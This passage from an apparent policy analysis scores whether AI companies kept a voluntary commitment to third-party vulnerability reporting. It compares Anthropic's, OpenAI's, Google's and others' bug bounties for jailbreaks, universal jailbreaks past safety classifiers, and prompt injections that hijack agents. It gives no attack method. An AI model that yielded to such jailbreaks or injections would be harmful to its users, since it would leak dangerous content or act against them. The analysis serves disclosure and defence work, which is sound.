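Separate scores show which route each company took, but they are less good at showing how much it did. A company with 100% has not necessarily done twice as much as Google. Both of Anthropic's points are based on the same announcement about the same programme. Microsoft earned one point for a new AI bounty and another for a Copilot bounty under its existing terms, and these may well be a single programme.

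Even 50% is a poor result for a promise that a company could keep with one small contest, and Wang and colleagues called the low scores "especially surprising". They found nothing relevant for IBM, Nvidia or Stability AI, and no mention of AI in Palantir's existing bounties. Scale AI had offered prizes in a project called Humanity's Last Exam, but the scorers reasonably decided that it was not meant to reward people for disclosing weaknesses. Salesforce had a bounty but did not specify that the bounty covered its own AI.

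Under a stricter standard that requires companies to pay for jailbreaks, Anthropic is the only one of the sixteen signatories whose terms clearly qualified by the end of 2024, or 6% (own calculation). The share of companies judged to have kept the fourth commitment can therefore range from 6% to 50%, depending on how a reviewer reads one sentence.

### Invitation-only programmes

Some companies limit their bounties to invited researchers. This has advantages when the subject is dangerous, because a company may not want thousands of strangers trying to extract instructions for a biological weapon. But it also lets the company choose who looks for its mistakes. The White House text does not settle whether an invitation-only bounty meets the commitment, since invited researchers are still outsiders and it does not require a bounty to be open to everyone.

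Three signatories had programmes of this kind, and Wang and colleagues treated them differently:

- Anthropic earned a point for an invitation-only bounty for model safety issues.
- Inflection earned a point for a closed pilot programme in which it invited security researchers to look for vulnerabilities.
- Cohere mentioned an invitation-only bounty in its disclosure policy but got no point, because the scorers had "insufficient information to evaluate the activities of the bug bounty".

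Cohere's score of zero and Anthropic's point are both consistent with the criterion, which requires enough information for the public to judge what a programme does and how to take part. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), Anthropic offered up to $15,000, invited experienced researchers to apply, and would accept only flaws that could be repeated.

Inflection's point stands out because the recorded reason doesn't mention a reward, a way to apply, or whether the programme covered unsafe behaviour as well as security flaws. It includes barely more detail than the entry for Cohere. Inflection's own document may have contained more, but the two entries alone don't show why Inflection passed and Cohere failed.

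Treating the two companies alike would change the result slightly. If both pass, nine of the sixteen companies (56%) comply under the "either option" rule. If both fail, seven (44%) comply (own calculation).

Reviewers will keep meeting this problem because outsiders often can't see the terms of a private bounty. Piao and colleagues found ten AI vendors whose programmes were visible only to invited researchers. The fairest approach is probably to accept an invitation-only programme if the company publishes what it pays for, the range of rewards and how to apply. None of these facts would help an attacker. A company that publishes less should get a verdict of "found too little" rather than a failure.

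### The programmes since 2024

Anthropic has continued to pay for jailbreaks. Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that a new round had begun in May 2025, with up to $25,000 for a verified "universal" jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of questions. Limiting the bounty to universal jailbreaks answers an objection that Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, had raised. He told Axios that people broadly recognised all deployed models as "jailbreakable to some extent", so a company that paid for every jailbreak would mostly be paying to learn what it already knew.

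As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is still fairly narrow. It covers only jailbreaks that get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers and reveal substantial amounts of harmful information. These classifiers are filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. Applicants need Anthropic's approval. Researchers must report ordinary software flaws separately, under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Most companies instead pay for software flaws and exclude jailbreaks.

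OpenAI made the biggest change. On 25 March 2026, two years and eight months after signing the commitments, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The program pays for prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time, and for other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, but OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for particular dangers, such as getting biological weapons information out of GPT-5.

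OpenAI still partly holds to its earlier argument. It may pay for reports of problems outside the listed categories if a flaw leads directly to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It still prefers problems it can fix, but it has accepted that these include some model behaviour.

Google's experience supports this. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) reports that by December 2024 the company had received over 140 submissions about its generative AI products and paid out more than $50,000. About one submission in six, or roughly 23 (own calculation), led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's wider programme. But because Google excluded jailbreaks, these figures don't show how many jailbreaks it could have fixed.

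The table shows the latest terms for four of the companies.

| Company and date | Pays for some model-behaviour flaws | Pays for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Yes | Yes, from approved applicants |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Yes | Only in private campaigns |
| Google, July 2025 | Yes, including prompt attacks | No |
| Meta, July 2025 | A few, such as extracting training data | No |

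Stein-Perlman's verdict on OpenAI would have to change, since the company now pays for reports of several kinds of unsafe behaviour. His criticism of Google and Meta still applied in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute found that Google's bounty excluded jailbreaks and Meta's covered only privacy and security. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for a new bounty. A programme that would justify that point now exists, but it opened more than a year after their cut-off.

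A bounty's terms also don't show how a company treats the reports it gets. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that many reporting channels require researchers to sign overly broad confidentiality agreements, and that developers grade submissions by rules they do not publish. Anthropic, for example, decides which jailbreaks qualify at its "sole criteria and discretion" and sets rewards with an internal scoring guide. A researcher whose report earns nothing may have no way to challenge the decision and no right to publish the flaw.

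AI Frontiers proposes that developers publish their rules for grading jailbreaks, and that an independent clearinghouse later collect and assess reports and pass them to every affected company. A clearinghouse could also count how many valid reports each company received and how many it acted on. Reviewers could then judge compliance with the fourth commitment by what the bounties achieved as well as by what the companies offered to pay for.
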